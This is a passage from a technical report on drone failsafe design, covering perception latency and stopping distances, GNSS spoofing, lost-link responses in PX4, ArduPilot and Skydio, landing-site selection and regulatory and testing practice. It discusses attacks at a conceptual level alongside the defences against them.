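| 0.3 s | 15.6 m | 11.7 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 19.2 m | 10.3 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 24.0 m | 8.7 m/s | 3.8 m/s |

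With 15 m of sensor range, quadrupling the latency reduces this drone's speed by 2.2 m/s. Switching to a fallback sensor with 5 m of range reduces it by 5.6 m/s, even if the latency stays the same.

#### What experiments have found

Davide Falanga and colleagues derived a similar limit in 2019 for a drone that dodges a stationary obstacle instead of stopping. In the notation of the radar study, which adopts their formula, it is

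v = R/(t + 2√(w/a))

where R is the sensing range, w is how far the drone must move sideways and a is now its sideways acceleration. The square-root term is the time the drone needs to move aside and stop there.

With 2 m of range, 0.8 m of sideways movement and 10 m/s² of acceleration, the speed limit is 3.38 m/s for an ordinary camera with 26 ms of latency, 3.43 m/s for a stereo camera with 17 ms, and 3.49 m/s for an event camera with 7 ms. The event camera has about a quarter of the ordinary camera's latency but raises the limit by only 3%, because the dodge itself takes 0.57 s. An overload that raised the latency to 0.6 s would halve the limit to 1.7 m/s.

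A quadrotor also has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. In 2021, *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* added the time this takes to the formula. The paper compared the predicted limits with tests in which a quadrotor had to fly around a pole, with ten attempts at each speed for every navigation method.

In the newer measurements on the Raspberry Pi, range also mattered more than processing speed. The radar system took a median of 75 ms indoors and 48 ms outdoors from first detecting a ball to commanding a dodge. Most of the indoor delay was the time the software needed to decide that a dodge was necessary. An earlier event-camera system processed its data about 10 ms faster, but at 14.6 m/s that is only 15 cm of travel. The event-camera system dodged objects from about 3 m away, whereas the radar drone reacted at an average of 8 to 9.5 m when hovering outdoors.

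Dropping frames still makes the software react later. The researchers replayed 300 recorded throws using only every third radar frame, or 33 a second instead of 100. The median distance at which the software reacted fell from 3.74 m to 3.21 m. If every ball had been heading for the centre of the drone, the number of throws in which the software reacted early enough would have fallen from 283 to 183. For the smallest ball, it would have fallen from 90 out of 100 to 36. The actual balls were slightly off centre and needed a smaller dodge, so the number fell only from 298 to 288.

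### Inputs that slow perception

Most depth networks perform the same number of calculations on every image, but a program that tracks objects takes longer when it has more of them to follow. It compares each new detection with each object it is already tracking, so 20 detections and 20 tracked objects give 400 pairs, while 300 detections and 1,700 tracked objects give 510,000. Lidar and radar software that groups points into objects can also take longer in a complicated scene. An event camera produces more data when the drone turns quickly or a light flickers.

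An attacker can overload a drone's computer with images that make it detect large numbers of false objects. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots and vehicles. Altered images increased the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 ms to 140 ms. False objects stay in the tracker's memory for several frames, so the delay can continue after the altered images stop.

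The effect on the whole system depends on how much of the normal processing time the slowed step takes. If that share is f and the step becomes A times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

1 + f·(A − 1)

In the Jetson test, A was about 43. If tracking normally took 5% of the drone's 0.15 s latency, the latency would triple to about 0.46 s, and the drone would need 17.6 m to stop from 12 m/s. If tracking took 1%, the latency would rise only to 0.21 s.

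The danger can be smaller than published slowdowns suggest. Gu and colleagues discuss an independent evaluation of four attacks on a different step, in which object-detection software removes duplicate detections. The attacks failed when the evaluators changed the version or size of the detection network. The evaluators also concluded that, on a graphics processor, the attacks could not create enough work to exceed even a 100 ms limit. They based this conclusion on processing times measured with artificial inputs and did not time every attack on every computer.

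The evidence on collisions comes from cars. In one simulation of a self-driving car, a slowdown attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. That result depends on the car's software continuing to drive while its perception was late, so it is weak evidence about a drone that slows down or stops in that situation. The attack also worked by slowing the object tracker, which is absent from a drone whose depth network feeds a planner directly.

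### Keeping the work within limits

An engineer can start by measuring the whole system's latency under the worst combination of tasks, with the fallback on, every monitor running and the chip hot. The average latency is not enough, because if one frame in 100 takes 0.6 s, a drone that processes 15 frames a second will have such a delay about every 7 seconds.

#### Priorities and fewer runs

Stabilising the aircraft has the highest priority, followed by state estimation and emergency braking, while video recording and detailed mapping can wait. Setting priorities on the main processor is not enough, because a low-priority neural network can still occupy the graphics processor or shared memory when an urgent task needs it. Some low-priority tasks therefore have to stop altogether during a fault.

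The depth network is a good one to run less often once the monitor has rejected its output, but the software still needs some of its results to tell when the cameras have recovered. In the earlier example, running the network and its monitor half as often after the switch lowers the load from 93% to 57%. On the hot chip, the load falls to 71%.

#### Old frames and time limits

Every sensor reading should carry its capture time so that later software can reject it if it is too old. A one-frame queue prevents a backlog, but it does not help if a single frame takes a full second to process. The planner therefore also needs a time limit for each result. If no result arrives in time, the planner should treat the area ahead as unknown and slow down instead of continuing with the last depth image.

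Limiting the number of objects the software processes helps prevent overload from both crowded scenes and attacks, and the software does not need to distinguish between them. Gu and colleagues stress that the limit must apply before the slow step, because limiting that step's results does not reduce its work. In the Jetson test, limiting the objects entering the comparison cut the tracking time under attack from 140 ms to 12.6 ms. Also removing suspicious tracks cut it to 6.3 ms. In another system, a slow step before the limit still took almost 11 seconds, so every step with a variable workload needs its own limit.

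A limit can also discard real obstacles. One limit that kept a tracker running at almost normal speed under attack let through only 42% of the real detections in normal images. A drone's software should keep the objects the drone could hit soonest and discard distant ones first.

#### A simple controller on separate hardware

The fast control loops should not depend on the computer that runs the neural networks. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of very light drones that fit in a hand, reports that these aircraft have to stabilise themselves 30 to 80 times for every camera update and can become unstable if perception or communication is interrupted for more than 20 to 40 ms. Larger drones react more slowly and tolerate longer gaps. The radar quadrotor has a separate flight controller that runs PX4, so a delay on the Raspberry Pi would not directly stop the loops that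 keep the aircraft level.

An engineer can go further by connecting a radar or range sensor directly to the flight controller and programming the controller to brake when the measured distance falls below the stopping distance at the current speed plus a safety margin. This check needs only a few calculations and takes the same time whatever the scene contains. Engineers call this design a simplex architecture. A complex controller flies the aircraft until a simpler one, whose behaviour they can verify, has to take over.

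The backup must not rely on anything affected by the fault it is meant to cover. If it takes its speed from a state estimator corrupted by false satellite signals, it may brake too late. At a true speed of 12 m/s and an estimated speed of 8 m/s, the braking rule would allow only 6.5 m for a stop that takes 13.8 m. Radar can help here too, because it measures how fast the drone is approaching a stationary obstacle without using GNSS. The failure of a shared power supply or cable can also disable both computers at once.

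#### Slowing down before the switch

The drone can continuously calculate its safe speed from its current sensing range and the latency it measures in flight. With 5 m of range and 0.6 s of latency, the safe speed is at most 4.9 m/s. But a drone that loses its cameras at 12 m/s flies 7.2 m during the latency, then needs another 1.2 s and 10 m to brake to that speed. The fallback cannot guarantee a stop during those 17 m.

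The drone has to cover that distance through space its cameras had already found to be clear. If the cameras have a range of only 15 m, the drone was flying too fast for this fallback before the fault. The engineer can fit a fallback with a longer range or set a lower speed limit for normal flight. Slowing down at the first few suspicious frames also shortens the distance the fallback cannot cover.

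## Programming the response to a lost link or a lost position

A drone that loses its cameras can slow down and switch to a fallback sensor. If it loses its radio link, nobody can give it new instructions, and if it loses its position, its software may be unable to navigate home. In either case, the drone carries out a failsafe the operator chose before take-off.

Many links are lost by accident. The US Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026) warns that a handheld radio within 12 inches (30 cm) of a Skydio X10 controller can disable the controller, sometimes permanently, after which the drone returns automatically. Returning is sensible then because the drone's positioning and cameras still work. It can be dangerous if a jammer has cut the link, because GNSS may have failed too.

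### What each response needs

| Response | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Correct position, working obstacle sensors, enough charge | No pilot can intervene |
| Hover | Correct position or speed over the ground | Uses up charge, drifts if the reference is false |
| Return home | Correct position and heading, a clear route, charge for the way back | Flight to the wrong place |
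| Climb | Correct height, free space above | Branches, bridges, other aircraft, stronger wind |
| Land | Height, speed over the ground, clear ground below | People, traffic, water |
| Descend without a position | Height and attitude | Drifts with the wind |
| Cut power | Nothing | Falls, unless it has a parachute |

Wind can make a drone's return flight take much longer than its outbound flight. A drone that flies at 12 m/s through the air covers 1.5 km in 88 seconds with a 5 m/s tailwind, but needs 214 seconds to return against the same wind. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes an optional function that starts the return when the battery's remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home. Without a valid global position, this function never triggers and gives no warning. Only the simpler limit on battery charge then protects the drone, and that limit is the same at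 any distance from home.

Many drones climb before they return, to clear obstacles. Skydio says the default return height for its X10 is 200 feet (61 m) above the launch point. That clears most trees and houses on level ground, but it may be too low for a drone that took off in a valley. A drone under a bridge has to move sideways before it can climb.

Cutting power makes sense only if the aircraft would otherwise do more harm, for example by flying into an airport's approach path. The two MK30 crashes happened after software cut power by mistake. PX4's most severe response, which is disabled by default, can also release a parachute.

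### The timers that start a failsafe

An autopilot detects a lost link by measuring the time since the last message. PX4 has separate timers for the pilot's controls and the ground station. The timer for the controls must be short because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timer runs out. At 12 m/s, the drone flies 12 m without pilot control for each second on the timer.

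The main settings differ between systems. The table draws on PX4's page, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* and Skydio's *Drone as First Responder RPIC Reference Card*, a checklist for remote pilots.

| System | Wait after losing the link | Response to a lost link | Response to a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 | Chosen by the user, followed by a short hold | Hold, return, land or cut power | Return if possible, otherwise land or descend |
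| ArduPilot, multicopters | 5 s by default for the ground station | Continue, brake, return, retrace the path or land | Land by default |
| Skydio X10 | 10 s by default, up to 180 s | Return by default, or hover | Use the cameras if only GNSS fails, descend if both fail |

During PX4's hold, the pilot can reconnect or choose another response. If several failsafes start together, PX4 carries out the most severe one. For example, a drone may be set to return when it loses the pilot's controls and to land when it loses the ground station. If one radio carries both links and fails, the drone will land. An assessor should test these combinations, since each setting can look reasonable by itself.

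According to Skydio (2024), the X10 continues an automatic task until its wait timer runs out, but hovers if a pilot was flying it manually. A long wait therefore lets a drone on an automatic route fly a considerable distance without supervision.

ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap receivers keep sending the last stick positions after losing the transmitter, so the autopilot cannot detect the loss and the failsafe timer does not start. The page recommends checking for this on the ground, with the propellers removed, by switching off the transmitter.

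When the link returns, an ArduPilot drone stays in its failsafe mode until the pilot selects another. This prevents a weak link from repeatedly switching the aircraft between its mission and its return flight.

#### When an autopilot declares the position lost

PX4 treats the position as lost if no suitable sensor has corrected the position estimate for a set time or, on a hovering aircraft, if the estimated error exceeds a limit. In automatic flight, a multicopter tries to return if it still has a valid global position. It lands if it has only a local estimate of its movement, and descends if it has neither.

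A convincing false GNSS signal may meet neither condition. PX4 can also compare two GNSS receivers and report a fault if their horizontal positions differ by more than 5 m for 2 seconds, although by default it only issues a warning. This check may miss false signals that both receivers accept.

ArduPilot checks for disagreement between sensors. Its *EKF Failsafe* describes warning values for the compass, position and velocity, which run from 0 (trustworthy) to 1 (untrustworthy). The failsafe starts when any two exceed a limit for 1 second. In the forum thread *GPS Glitch is not resulting in EKF failsafe*, a user reported that only the velocity value of a six-rotor drone had crossed the limit of 0.8. The expected landing never started, and the pilot recovered by switching to a mode that holds height without GPS.

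### When returning home makes things worse

False satellite signals can make a returning drone fly to the wrong place. As on any planned route, the controller moves the drone in the opposite direction to the position error, so a false offset of 50 m to the east brings it to a point 50 m west of home, where there may be a road. If the offset grows by 1 m/s, a drone that uses GNSS to hover for 30 seconds before landing drifts another 30 m. If the false position stays fixed, the drone never reaches home and keeps flying until another failsafe stops it.

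ArduPilot's protection against GPS errors can fail during such a return. The filter at first rejects a sudden jump in GPS position, but if the new position persists for about 7 seconds, the filter normally resets its estimate to match GPS. This corrects the estimate when the filter was wrong and GPS was right, but under spoofing it can replace a good estimate with a false position.

If interference cuts the ground-station link just as a false fixed position appears, the link failsafe starts a return after 5 seconds, using an estimate still based on earlier, genuine data. About 2 seconds later, the filter adopts the false position and the drone changes course. ArduPilot's estimator failsafe may land the drone before this happens, but only if two of its warning values exceed the limit for long enough.

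Jamming is easier to recognise but leaves fewer choices. A jammed drone without visual odometry can estimate its movement only from its motion sensors, its heading and the wind. ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* describes an optional way to return home using these estimates. The drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing GPS, then turns for home and lands if it has not arrived within a set time. If its wind estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, it will be about 60 m off course after a minute.

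An earlier GNSS error can still misdirect a camera-guided return. Skydio says that if its older X2 drone loses GPS during a GPS-based return, the drone uses its cameras to fly to the last known GPS point, then to the launch point if GPS stays unavailable. If spoofing began before the loss, that GPS point may be wrong. The launch point is the safer target if the software stored it relative to the path the cameras measured.

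#### How much link and compass faults contribute to flyaways

*Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk*, from Airbus's research project Altiscope, models how combinations of faults cause flyaways, in which a drone leaves its intended area and no one can bring it back. In the model, a flyaway requires at least two of four problems: a compass error, a lost link, a GNSS failure or a home point that the drone cannot reach.

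The researchers ranked each fault by its Fussell-Vesely importance, roughly the share of failures that involve it. Link loss or degradation scored 0.45 for flyaways. Three compass faults (poor calibration, interference and hardware failure) scored about 0.28 each. These shares add up to more than 1 because every flyaway involves at least two faults.

In the model of all uncontrolled crashes, the same faults scored below 0.0001, while four weather hazards scored 0.14 each. But the researchers assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them, and in the model a flyaway requires two simultaneous faults, while many other crashes require only one. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which faults to investigate, but not for predicting how often drones will fly away.

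A drone could be much more likely to lose both its link and GNSS on the same flight if the failures share a cause. Suppose each fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 10,000. If a tenth of link failures come from interference that also blocks GNSS, both happen on about one flight in 1,000.

Project Altiscope describes a return that fails for a similar reason. While a drone is inspecting power lines, a nearby radio transmitter cuts its link and disturbs its compass. The drone starts a correctly programmed return but flies in the wrong direction, out of its permitted area and into the path of arriving aircraft.

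### A response for each combination of faults

Software can choose a response based on whether the link works, whether the position has passed a check against an independent source, and whether the cameras support both obstacle avoidance and visual odometry. The responses proposed below are for a quadrotor, since a fixed-wing drone cannot hover.

| Link | Position trusted | Cameras usable | Response |
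|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop, then let the pilot bring the drone back slowly along its outward path |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ignore GNSS, hover with the cameras, and let the pilot steer by video |
| Yes | No | No | Brake and hold height, give a pilot with a direct view control, otherwise descend |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wait briefly, then fly to the nearest prepared landing place |
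| No | Yes | No | Retrace the outward path slowly and land at a prepared place |
| No | No | Yes | Ignore GNSS, retrace the path by camera, or choose a landing place from the images |
| No | No | No | Brake, then descend, with a parachute if fitted |

A drone with a trusted position but no usable cameras should retrace its path because it has already flown through that space safely, while the direct route home may contain a crane that is missing from the map. A vehicle or another drone may have moved into the outward path since then. A radar fallback reduces that risk and allows a higher speed.

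The position estimate also becomes less reliable when the cameras fail, because without visual odometry the drone may not detect a slow false drift. A drone without usable cameras should therefore land at a nearby prepared place, even if it has enough charge to fly home.

If the link and the cameras work but the position is false, the pilot needs a clear warning, because the moving map may show the drone in the wrong place. A pilot who follows the map would repeat the autopilot's mistake, but the video still shows the drone's real surroundings.

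A drone that loses both GPS and visual odometry is much harder to manage from a distance. According to Skydio's card, an X10 in this state starts an emergency landing in a mode that lets it drift. A pilot with a handheld controller can steer during the landing, but one using Skydio's remote software cannot, so a working link may make little difference to a remote operator. Skydio also notes that this mode disables obstacle avoidance.

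When only the link has failed, a short hover gives the link time to recover. If it doesn't, the nearest prepared landing site is usually a better destination than home. If a delivery drone is 200 m from a clear landing pad and 3 km from its base, continuing to the pad puts fewer people at risk than turning back.

If the link and GNSS fail within seconds of each other, the software should treat a common cause as likely, even if GNSS soon returns with a strong signal. It should ignore GNSS until the GNSS position has again matched the odometry for long enough to rule out a false signal. The drone can navigate by camera back to where both signals last worked.

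The last case has no good option. A hovering drone would drift while its battery drained, and returning would be guesswork. The operator can limit the harm in advance by choosing a route over empty ground and fitting a parachute. Skydio's card lists lost and degraded GPS but not the case in which GPS appears healthy but gives a false position, so an operator needs another check to detect it.

### Returning and landing without satellites

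#### Retracing the outward path

During the outward flight, visual odometry records the drone's path as a series of movements. To bring the drone back, the software reverses the order and direction of those movements. If the odometry drifts by 1% of the distance flown, a drone that flies 1 km out and 1 km back could end up about 20 m from its starting point.

Stored images can reduce this error. When the drone reaches a place it photographed on the way out, the software can match details in the old and new images and correct its estimated position. Matching is harder if the light has changed or the camera now faces the other way, and water or uniform fields may have no details to match.

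Skydio's X10 has a setting called Backtrack, off by default, that makes the drone return along the path it flew. If it can't backtrack, it climbs and flies back over the obstacles. An operator who expects jamming among buildings should test Backtrack with GNSS disabled, because a path recorded with GNSS could include a false position.

Retracing every turn can also use too much charge. A survey drone may have flown 5 km back and forth while staying within 300 m of home. Software can remove a loop from the recorded path if the drone returned to nearly the same point and no obstacle lies between the two positions.

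#### Choosing a landing place from images

A landing place must be flat, large enough and free of people, and the drone must have a clear path to it. Software can check flatness by fitting a plane to the depth readings and measuring its slope and the height of any bumps.

These readings become less accurate with height. With the stereo cameras from the earlier examples, an error of half a pixel changes a measured distance of 20 m by several metres, so the drone cannot reliably check for a kerb from that height. At 2 m, the error is about 5 cm. The drone should therefore choose a promising area by its appearance, descend partway and check again, while keeping enough charge to move elsewhere.

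When the X10 is set to land after hovering without a link, it uses its cameras to find a safe place. According to the same page, it descends vertically instead if its battery is low and its visual navigation is degraded, for example in poor light without its night-flight equipment. It then lands on whatever is below it, which is another reason to plan routes over empty ground.

#### Preparing a landing before the alarm

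A flat place can still be a bad place to land. Large AI models can recognise hazards such as a burning roof, but they may take too long to answer during an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a method that prepares safe destinations while the flight is still normal.

Before any alarm, a model that processes images and text marks possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, in a camera image. The software uses depth readings to convert these points to 3D coordinates, which it stores. A language model also lists hazards to avoid, such as people or high temperatures.

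The software then prepares a fast test for each hazard. A text-embedding model turns descriptions into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that similar meanings have similar vectors. The distance between a description x and a hazard h is

D = 1 − (x·h)/(|x||h|)

A small distance D means that a scene's description is close in meaning to a hazard such as "near human". The researchers use descriptions of safe scenes to set a limit for each hazard. For example, they could choose the limit so that 95% of the safe descriptions are at least that far from "near human". The software treats a new place as dangerous if its description's distance from a hazard is below that hazard's limit.

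When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, the drone loads its stored landing sites. An object detector describes what is near each possible path, the hazard test checks those descriptions, and a planner looks for a safe route. If the planner finds no safe route to one site, it tries another.

| Step on the test drone | Average time | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest landing places | 5.8 s | Before the alarm |
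| List hazards | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | Before the alarm |
| Set limits for the hazard test | 3.9 to 5.4 s, depending on the model | Before the alarm |
| Test a description | 0.011 s | After the alarm |
| Plan a route | 1.28 s | After the alarm |

A drone flying at 12 m/s covers 15 m during the 1.25 s its planner takes to run, so it should be slowing down in space known to be clear before the planner finishes.

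In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. It failed only when every roof was unsafe. One competing method planned routes close to a fire engine or a rooftop party because it considered only collisions. Another kept 4 m away from every detected object, dangerous or not, and often found no route.

The researchers also tested the method on a real quadrotor among model buildings. One roof was on fire, another had a ladder and warning tape, and a third had parked vehicles. The drone landed safely on a roof garden. This shows that the steps can work together on a small aircraft, but one scene is not enough to tell how reliable they are.

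The test recognised hazards less reliably in data from a walking robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, it identified 82% of unsafe descriptions and accepted 98% of safe ones, but with another model it identified only 51% of the unsafe ones. An engineer should therefore check the chosen model on descriptions from the drone's own cameras.

FORTRESS does not yet handle a lost position. In the real flight, motion-capture cameras in the room located the drone. Outdoors, a false position would shift the stored landing places unless the software kept them relative to a camera-based map. A drone without a link would also need its embedding model, or stored results from one, on board, but the hardware test used an OpenAI model that normally runs on the company's servers.

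#### Descending at a controlled rate

If neither GNSS nor the cameras work, the drone can still use its IMU to stay level and a barometer to control its descent. It should brake first, because the IMU's speed estimate stays useful for only a few seconds. After that, a level drone gradually drifts with the wind.

A faster descent reduces wind drift but makes the impact harder. From 60 m, a descent at 1 m/s takes a minute, during which a 5 m/s wind could carry the drone up to 300 m. At 3 m/s it takes 20 seconds and the drift is at most 100 m, but the drone hits the ground with nine times as much kinetic energy from the descent. Descending at 3 m/s to a height of 10 m and then at 1 m/s takes about 27 seconds and limits the drift to roughly 130 m. A very fast vertical descent is also risky because a quadrotor can become unstable in its own downwash.

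A recent wind estimate can reduce the drift. If the drone was tilting 8° into the wind to hover before it lost its position, it can keep that tilt during the descent. If the wind estimate is off by 1 m/s, the drift over 27 seconds falls to about 27 m. The method depends on a correct heading and a steady wind, so gusts between buildings can still carry the drone into a wall.

### Acting early or waiting for certainty

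Waiting gives a brief fault time to pass, but if the drone's position estimate is slowly drifting away from its true position, the error keeps growing. Landing immediately prevents that, but creates a new danger if the alarm was false.

ArduPilot leaves this choice partly to the user. Its page suggests raising the failsafe limit to between 0.8 and 1.0 to avoid unnecessary landings, although this makes the flyaway longer when the fault is real. A limit as low as 0.6 gives an earlier response but can trigger a landing during sharp manoeuvres. ArduPilot's developers have worried about false alarms for years. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, objected that a proposed timer might start an unexpected return or landing whenever someone disconnected the ground station.

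A simple calculation shows why one limit cannot suit every place. Let N be the harm of an unnecessary landing and M the harm of flying on with a real fault. If p is the probability that the alarm is correct, landing is the better choice when

p > N/(N + M)

Over an empty field, N might be a hundredth of M, so a probability of 1% is enough to justify landing. Over a street, N might be a fifth of M, which raises the required probability to 17%. In the earlier example of rare glare, about 8% of the monitor's flags were correct, which would justify landing in the field but not in the street.

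An unnecessary landing in a street can injure a pedestrian with the propellers or make a driver swerve. A car may run over the drone and damage its battery, which can then catch fire. Any medical supplies on board arrive late or not at all. Even a low rate of false alarms matters for a large fleet. At one false alarm per ten flight hours, a fleet that flies 1,000 hours a month would make 100 unnecessary landings a month if every false alarm triggered a landing.

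The response should therefore become stronger as the evidence grows. A few suspicious readings justify slowing down and comparing more sensors. If the doubt continues, the drone can hover, as long as it doesn't rely on the suspicious position. It can then go back along its path or fly to a prepared landing place, and land where it is only as a last resort. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar sequence for fixed-wing drones, which can circle after a short loss of the link and do more only if the loss continues.

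Responding early has fewer drawbacks if landing places are prepared along the route. If they are 500 m apart, the drone is never more than 250 m from the nearest one and can reach it within 21 seconds at 12 m/s. Without a trusted position, the drone has to find the landing place with its cameras, so markings that are easy to recognise from the air would help.

### What the rules ask for

On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the US Transportation Security Administration published *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, a proposal to add a new Part 108 to the aviation rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. In its summary, the FAA describes "performance-based regulations" for the design and operation of these aircraft. Such rules generally require a result and let manufacturers choose the method. A manufacturer would then have to show that a lost link leads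 to a safe outcome, and having a return-to-home button would not prove that.

The proposal would also leave more decisions to preprogrammed responses. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry groups objected because the emphasis on automation would effectively rule out direct manual control. Flight coordinators would give high-level commands instead. If the aircraft lost both its position and its cameras, the coordinators might be unable to steer it by hand.

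The rule is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the final version since 10 July. The FAA then missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next day (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Until the final text appears, manufacturers cannot know exactly what lost-link behaviour they will have to demonstrate.

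European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many flights that need individual approval. SORA divides the space around a flight into volumes. PX4's documentation explains how they correspond to failsafes:

- The drone normally stays inside the flight geography, the space for the planned flight.
- If it leaves that space, it enters the contingency volume and carries out a contingency procedure, such as hovering or returning.
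- If it also leaves the contingency volume, it carries out an emergency procedure, typically flight termination.

SORA's containment requirements are meant to keep a faulty drone away from people and aircraft outside the approved area. At the basic level, no single probable failure of the drone or of an external system it relies on, such as GNSS, should take it out of the flight geography and contingency volume. The requirements are stricter when the neighbouring area carries more risk, for example because it contains crowds.

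PX4's development version has two geofences for this purpose. The inner one can trigger a hover, and the outer one can terminate the flight. The gap between them has to be at least the drone's braking distance. In the earlier stopping example, braking and latency together took 13.8 m. PX4's documentation also advises allowing for wind and position errors. In the earlier sensor check, a false drift of 0.5 m/s could build up a 7.5 m offset before the alarm, so the gap would have to be at least 21.3 m, plus an allowance for wind.

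Both geofences fail if they rely on the same false position. An assessor should therefore ask which independent sensor would detect that the drone had left the fenced area, and whether the system that ends the flight would still work without GNSS and the radio link.

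## Testing the combined failures and judging the evidence

A drone can pass separate tests for false satellite signals, glare, overload and a lost link, and still crash when two of these faults happen together. Testing every combination in flight would be slow and dangerous, so engineers start with recorded data and move towards real flight in stages.

### From recorded data to open flight

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
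|---|---|---|
| Replay of flight logs with added faults | Whether an alarm fires amid real sensor noise, and how soon | How the drone would have reacted |
| Simulation | The drone's reactions, over thousands of runs | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware on the bench | Behaviour of the real receiver, processing delays, heat | Real movement, wind and vibration |
| Tethered or netted flight | Real movement and vibration at low risk | High speed, long distances |
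| Open flight | The whole aircraft in real surroundings | Rare failures, unless there are very many flights |

In a replay, an engineer adds a fault to the sensor data from a normal flight and runs the drone's software on the result. If the fault is a GNSS drift of 0.5 m/s, the GNSS position moves away from the route while the recorded drone stays on it. In a real flight with the same fault, the controller would keep the GNSS position on the route, so the drone would move away. The disagreement between GNSS and visual odometry grows at 0.5 m/s in both cases, so a replay is a fair test of a check that compares them. It is a poor test of a detector that looks for unusual movements, because the drone was flying normally when the data was recorded.

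A simulator calculates the drone's reactions, but it includes only the errors its programmers put in. Simulated GNSS noise often leaves out the lasting errors that reflections from buildings cause, and a simulated sun may lack the haze that a dirty lens adds. Engineers should fly some of the simulated scenarios with a real drone and compare the results. If the simulated drone stops in 10 m and the real one needs 12 m, a simulated stop 1 m short of a wall should count as a collision.

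On the bench, a satellite simulator can feed false signals to the real receiver through a cable. This tests the receiver's own checks, but not defences that depend on the signal's direction, because the cable bypasses the antenna. Engineers can also point a bright lamp at the cameras and measure worst-case latency as described earlier.

Tethers and nets limit the damage from a crash. They also limit speed, since the example drone needs 13.8 m just to stop from 12 m/s.

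The safest way to test a false position in flight is to have a small program add an offset to each reading as it passes from the receiver to the state estimator. A separate instrument records the true position, and a safety pilot can remove the offset at any time. This method transmits no spoofing signal, but it doesn't test the antenna or the receiver, so the bench tests have to cover those.

Few tests need live interference. Satellite navigation signals are so weak on arrival that even a low-power transmitter could cause errors in aircraft and ambulance navigation and in network clocks far outside the test area. The United States and most other countries therefore prohibit such transmissions without official permission. Shielded rooms keep the signals inside, but most are too small for a drone to do more than hover.

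### A hypothetical flight with four faults

Suppose a quadrotor flies at 10 m/s while false signals shift its GNSS position at 0.5 m/s. It compares GNSS with visual odometry and, with the settings from the earlier worked example, needs about 15 s to detect the drift. Its fallback is a lidar with a range of 15 m. The onboard computer is hot and already 90% loaded, and the lidar would raise the load to 116%. The operator has set the link timer to 5 s.

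| Time | Event | Alarm that should fire | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The GNSS position starts to drift | None yet | 0 m |
| 8 s | The drone turns into low sun | None yet | 4 m |
| 8.3 s | The monitor has flagged ten camera frames in a row, and the lidar takes over | Camera alarm, and a warning that nothing is checking GNSS | 4.2 m |
| 9.4 s | Results are 0.3 s old instead of 0.15 s | Latency alarm | 4.7 m |
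| 15 s | The GNSS check would have fired by now | None, because the check has no reference | 7.5 m |
| 20 s | The radio link fails | None until the timer runs out | 10 m |
| 25 s | The drone turns for home, away from the sun | Lost-link alarm | 12.5 m |
| 28 s | The cameras recover and odometry restarts | None | 14 m |
| 43 s | The restarted check detects the drift | GNSS alarm | 21.5 m |

The critical moment is at 8.3 s, when the GNSS check loses its reference. After that, the absence of a GNSS alarm is no longer evidence that the position is right. The estimator's innovation test doesn't help either, because GNSS is now the only source of horizontal position and the estimate follows it. The software needs a third state besides "normal" and "alarm", for a check that cannot run. It should treat an unchecked position as untrusted, and so respond to the lost link by braking and descending instead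 of retracing the path.

If frames wait in a queue during the overload, latency reaches 0.6 s at about 11.5 s, and the drone needs 14.3 m to stop. Half a second later, it can no longer stop within the lidar's 15 m range. The latency alarm at 9.4 s gives the drone time to slow down and run the depth network less often.

Another problem arises when the cameras recover at 28 s. If the restarted odometry takes its starting point from the state estimator, the 14 m error becomes part of the new reference. If the false drift had stopped at that moment, no alarm would have fired, and the drone would have landed 14 m from home.

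A better response at 8.3 s is to brake and turn the cameras away from the sun. This takes about 3 s, which is short enough for the IMU to cover the gap in camera data, so the check can continue with its original reference. The check should then detect the drift by about 15 s, while the pilot still has a link.

### How automated search finds failures

The outcome depends on when each fault starts and how strong it is. With five start times and five strengths for each of the four faults, there are 390,625 versions of this flight. Simulating them all in real time would take about 200 days.

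Random tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose a drone crashes only when five quantities, such as the drift speed and the height of the sun, each fall in a particular tenth of their range. Only one random scenario in 100,000 meets all five conditions, so 10,000 random runs have about a 10% chance of including one.

An automated search improves on this by learning from near misses. It gives each simulated flight a score:

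ρ = min(c − s)

The drone's true clearance from an obstacle is c, and the clearance it needs is s. The score, ρ, is the smallest value of c − s during the flight, and a negative score is a failure. In the cross-entropy method, the program might run 500 random scenarios, select the 50 with the lowest scores, and draw the next 500 from similar conditions. After several rounds, most runs are close to a failure. *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (Abbas, Bobba and colleagues, 2025) includes this method for modelling failures in its guidance on flight control. The report comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA.

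Panda's search, described earlier, found false positions that did far more harm than a simple offset.

The share of failures in such a search is not the failure rate in service, because the program deliberately chooses bad conditions. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each failure:

P = (1/N)·Σ p(x)/q(x)

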